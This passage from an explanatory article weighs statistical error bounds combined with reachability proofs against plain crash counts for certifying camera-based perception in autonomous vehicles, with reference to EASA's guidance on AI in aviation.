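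EASA also describes statistical bounds on a network's error as holding for almost all data sets, on average over all inputs. "Almost all data sets" is the outer probability of a nested claim, and the averaging over inputs is the weakness that the runway entrance exposed. The concept paper warns applicants to account for this averaging. It recommends looking for parts of the operating design domain where large errors cluster, then limiting the system's use there or changing its design. An engineer who followed this advice would probably find the entrance at the crossing, since its 30 runs have the largest errors in the data.

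Rarer conditions may not appear in the data. A condition that affects one run in 1,000 has a 22% chance of being absent from 1,500 random runs. According to Stefani (2026), EASA requires an applicant to demonstrate "completeness" of the operating design domain. Random sampling alone doesn't achieve this, because it represents each condition only as often as it occurs. But if the engineer adds runs in rare conditions, the sample no longer matches the mix of conditions the system encounters in use, so the engineer must either weight the runs in the conformal calculation or compute a separate bound for each condition.

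The concept paper relies on continued monitoring for premise 4. Applicants should detect inputs from outside the domain and define how the system responds to them. They should also record data while the system is in service, with thresholds and evaluation periods set in advance, to confirm that their design assumptions still hold.

These rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to operations where the human user is remote or absent. With nobody on board to take over, the camera system and its automatic backups would have to meet more of the safety target themselves. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for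 a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones.

### Why not count the crashes?

The most serious objection to the approach is that calibration already requires closed-loop runs with known true states, and those runs also show how often the system crashes. If none of the 1,500 calibration runs crashed, the crash rate is below 0.2% at 95% confidence, whereas the error bound and the proof give a limit of 5%. Counting crashes also requires fewer assumptions, because it doesn't use equations of motion or a verification tool. It takes almost no computing, while the reachable sets for Mountain Car with seven regions took 256 hours.

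The objection is correct if the question is how often this vehicle crashes under the test conditions. The combined method is worth using only if it helps answer other questions, and its defenders have three replies.

### Reusing the error limits

A crash count applies to one complete system, but error limits describe only perception, so a verifier can reuse them to compute new reachable sets if the engineer changes the brakes or the controller.

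Error limits calibrated on whole runs may not hold under a new controller. Geng and colleagues recorded all their runs under one controller, and a new one can take the vehicle to places those runs rarely reached. A new controller can also break the bound by keeping the vehicle longer in a place the runs did cover. Suppose that next to a reflective wall, each image has an independent 0.5% chance of an error above the limit. A car that takes two images there exceeds the limit in about 1% of runs, while a car with a slower controller that takes 20 images there exceeds it in about 9.5%. The network, the wall and the error distribution at each state are unchanged, but the slower car has more chances to make a large error. Weaker brakes or a heavier load could have the same effect, so changing the vehicle is no safer than changing the controller.

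The reply works better for perception models built state by state. Peper and colleagues built their Mountain Car model by placing the car in each of the 1,008 tiles of the state space and recording 100 position estimates there, instead of driving it, so the frequencies don't depend on how often a controller visits a tile. Cleaveland and colleagues keep the perception model separate from the model of the controller and the car until the final calculation. In their braking study, a perception model built from approaches at a constant speed still gave correct bounds when reused for a faster car that braked.

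This kind of reuse requires that the errors depend only on the state in the model, so motion blur at higher speed would invalidate a model that includes only distance. Errors in successive frames must also be independent, or the model must describe how they are related. The table shows what a change requires in the two extreme cases.

| Change | Limits calibrated on whole runs | Limits that hold at every state |
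|---|---|---|
| New unsafe area | Compare it with the existing reachable sets | Compare it with the existing reachable sets |
| New controller or vehicle | Record new runs and repeat the proof | Repeat the proof |
| Retrained network | Record new runs | Check the new network at every state |

The right-hand column describes full set conformance, which nobody has established for a realistic camera. Room-based calibration comes closer than most methods, but it tests only selected positions and can still fail in a permitted share of rooms.

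### Worst cases within the limits

The second reply is that a proof covers combinations of errors that test runs are unlikely to contain. If errors were independent and equally likely to point left or right, 20 in a row to the left would occur about once in a million 20-step runs. A test of 1,500 runs would almost certainly not include that case. The reachable sets account for it and for every other sequence of errors within the limits.

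Such sequences may be rare in the test and common later. For example, a slightly turned camera could push every estimate to the left. If the errors stay within the limits, the proof still applies whatever their distribution, but the crash count no longer applies because it came from a different distribution. This is the clearest advantage of the combined method. The proof also still applies if the starting positions change within $R_0$.

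This advantage holds only while the errors stay within the limits. The calibration doesn't guarantee that they will in new conditions, so the engineer needs labelled data or another sensor to check. The worst-case calculation doesn't cover runs with larger errors, so it doesn't reduce the 5% risk, but it does provide a safety margin. Geng and colleagues proved that their racing car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls whenever its errors are within the limits, whereas a count of crashes would show only that the car didn't hit them.

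### A requirement for the perception network

The third reply, which Astorga and colleagues give for perception contracts, is that error limits are a testable requirement for the network. Testing the network against a limit for each region of the state space shows where it needs improvement, whereas a crash count doesn't show whether perception or control was responsible.

Excessive errors are also more frequent than crashes, so detecting a change in their rate takes fewer runs. Suppose a new version of a network doubles the share of runs with an excessive error from 5% to 10%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting this takes about 435 runs of each version. Detecting a doubling of the crash rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 runs of each. Comparing error rates is useful only if excessive errors make crashes more likely, which depends on how closely the error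 limits match what the controller can tolerate.

Stored images can't fully replace new runs after a network is retrained. The retrained network makes different errors, so it steers the vehicle along a different path, where the camera captures different images. Replaying the old images can expose a bad network before it drives the vehicle, but good results don't establish the probability that the new closed loop is safe. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs between versions of a network as an open problem.

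The third reply is strongest when the requirement comes from the control system instead of from recorded runs. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that analyses the vehicle and controller without a network, allowing for any error in the estimates, and derives the weakest condition on the sequence of estimates that keeps the system safe. Engineers can do this before they train a network. The method needs no calibration runs, so the requirement doesn't depend on the controller used to collect data. If the requirement is too strict to meet, they can redesign the controller before spending money on data. They still need closed-loop runs later to measure how often the finished network meets the requirement, and they can count crashes in the same runs.
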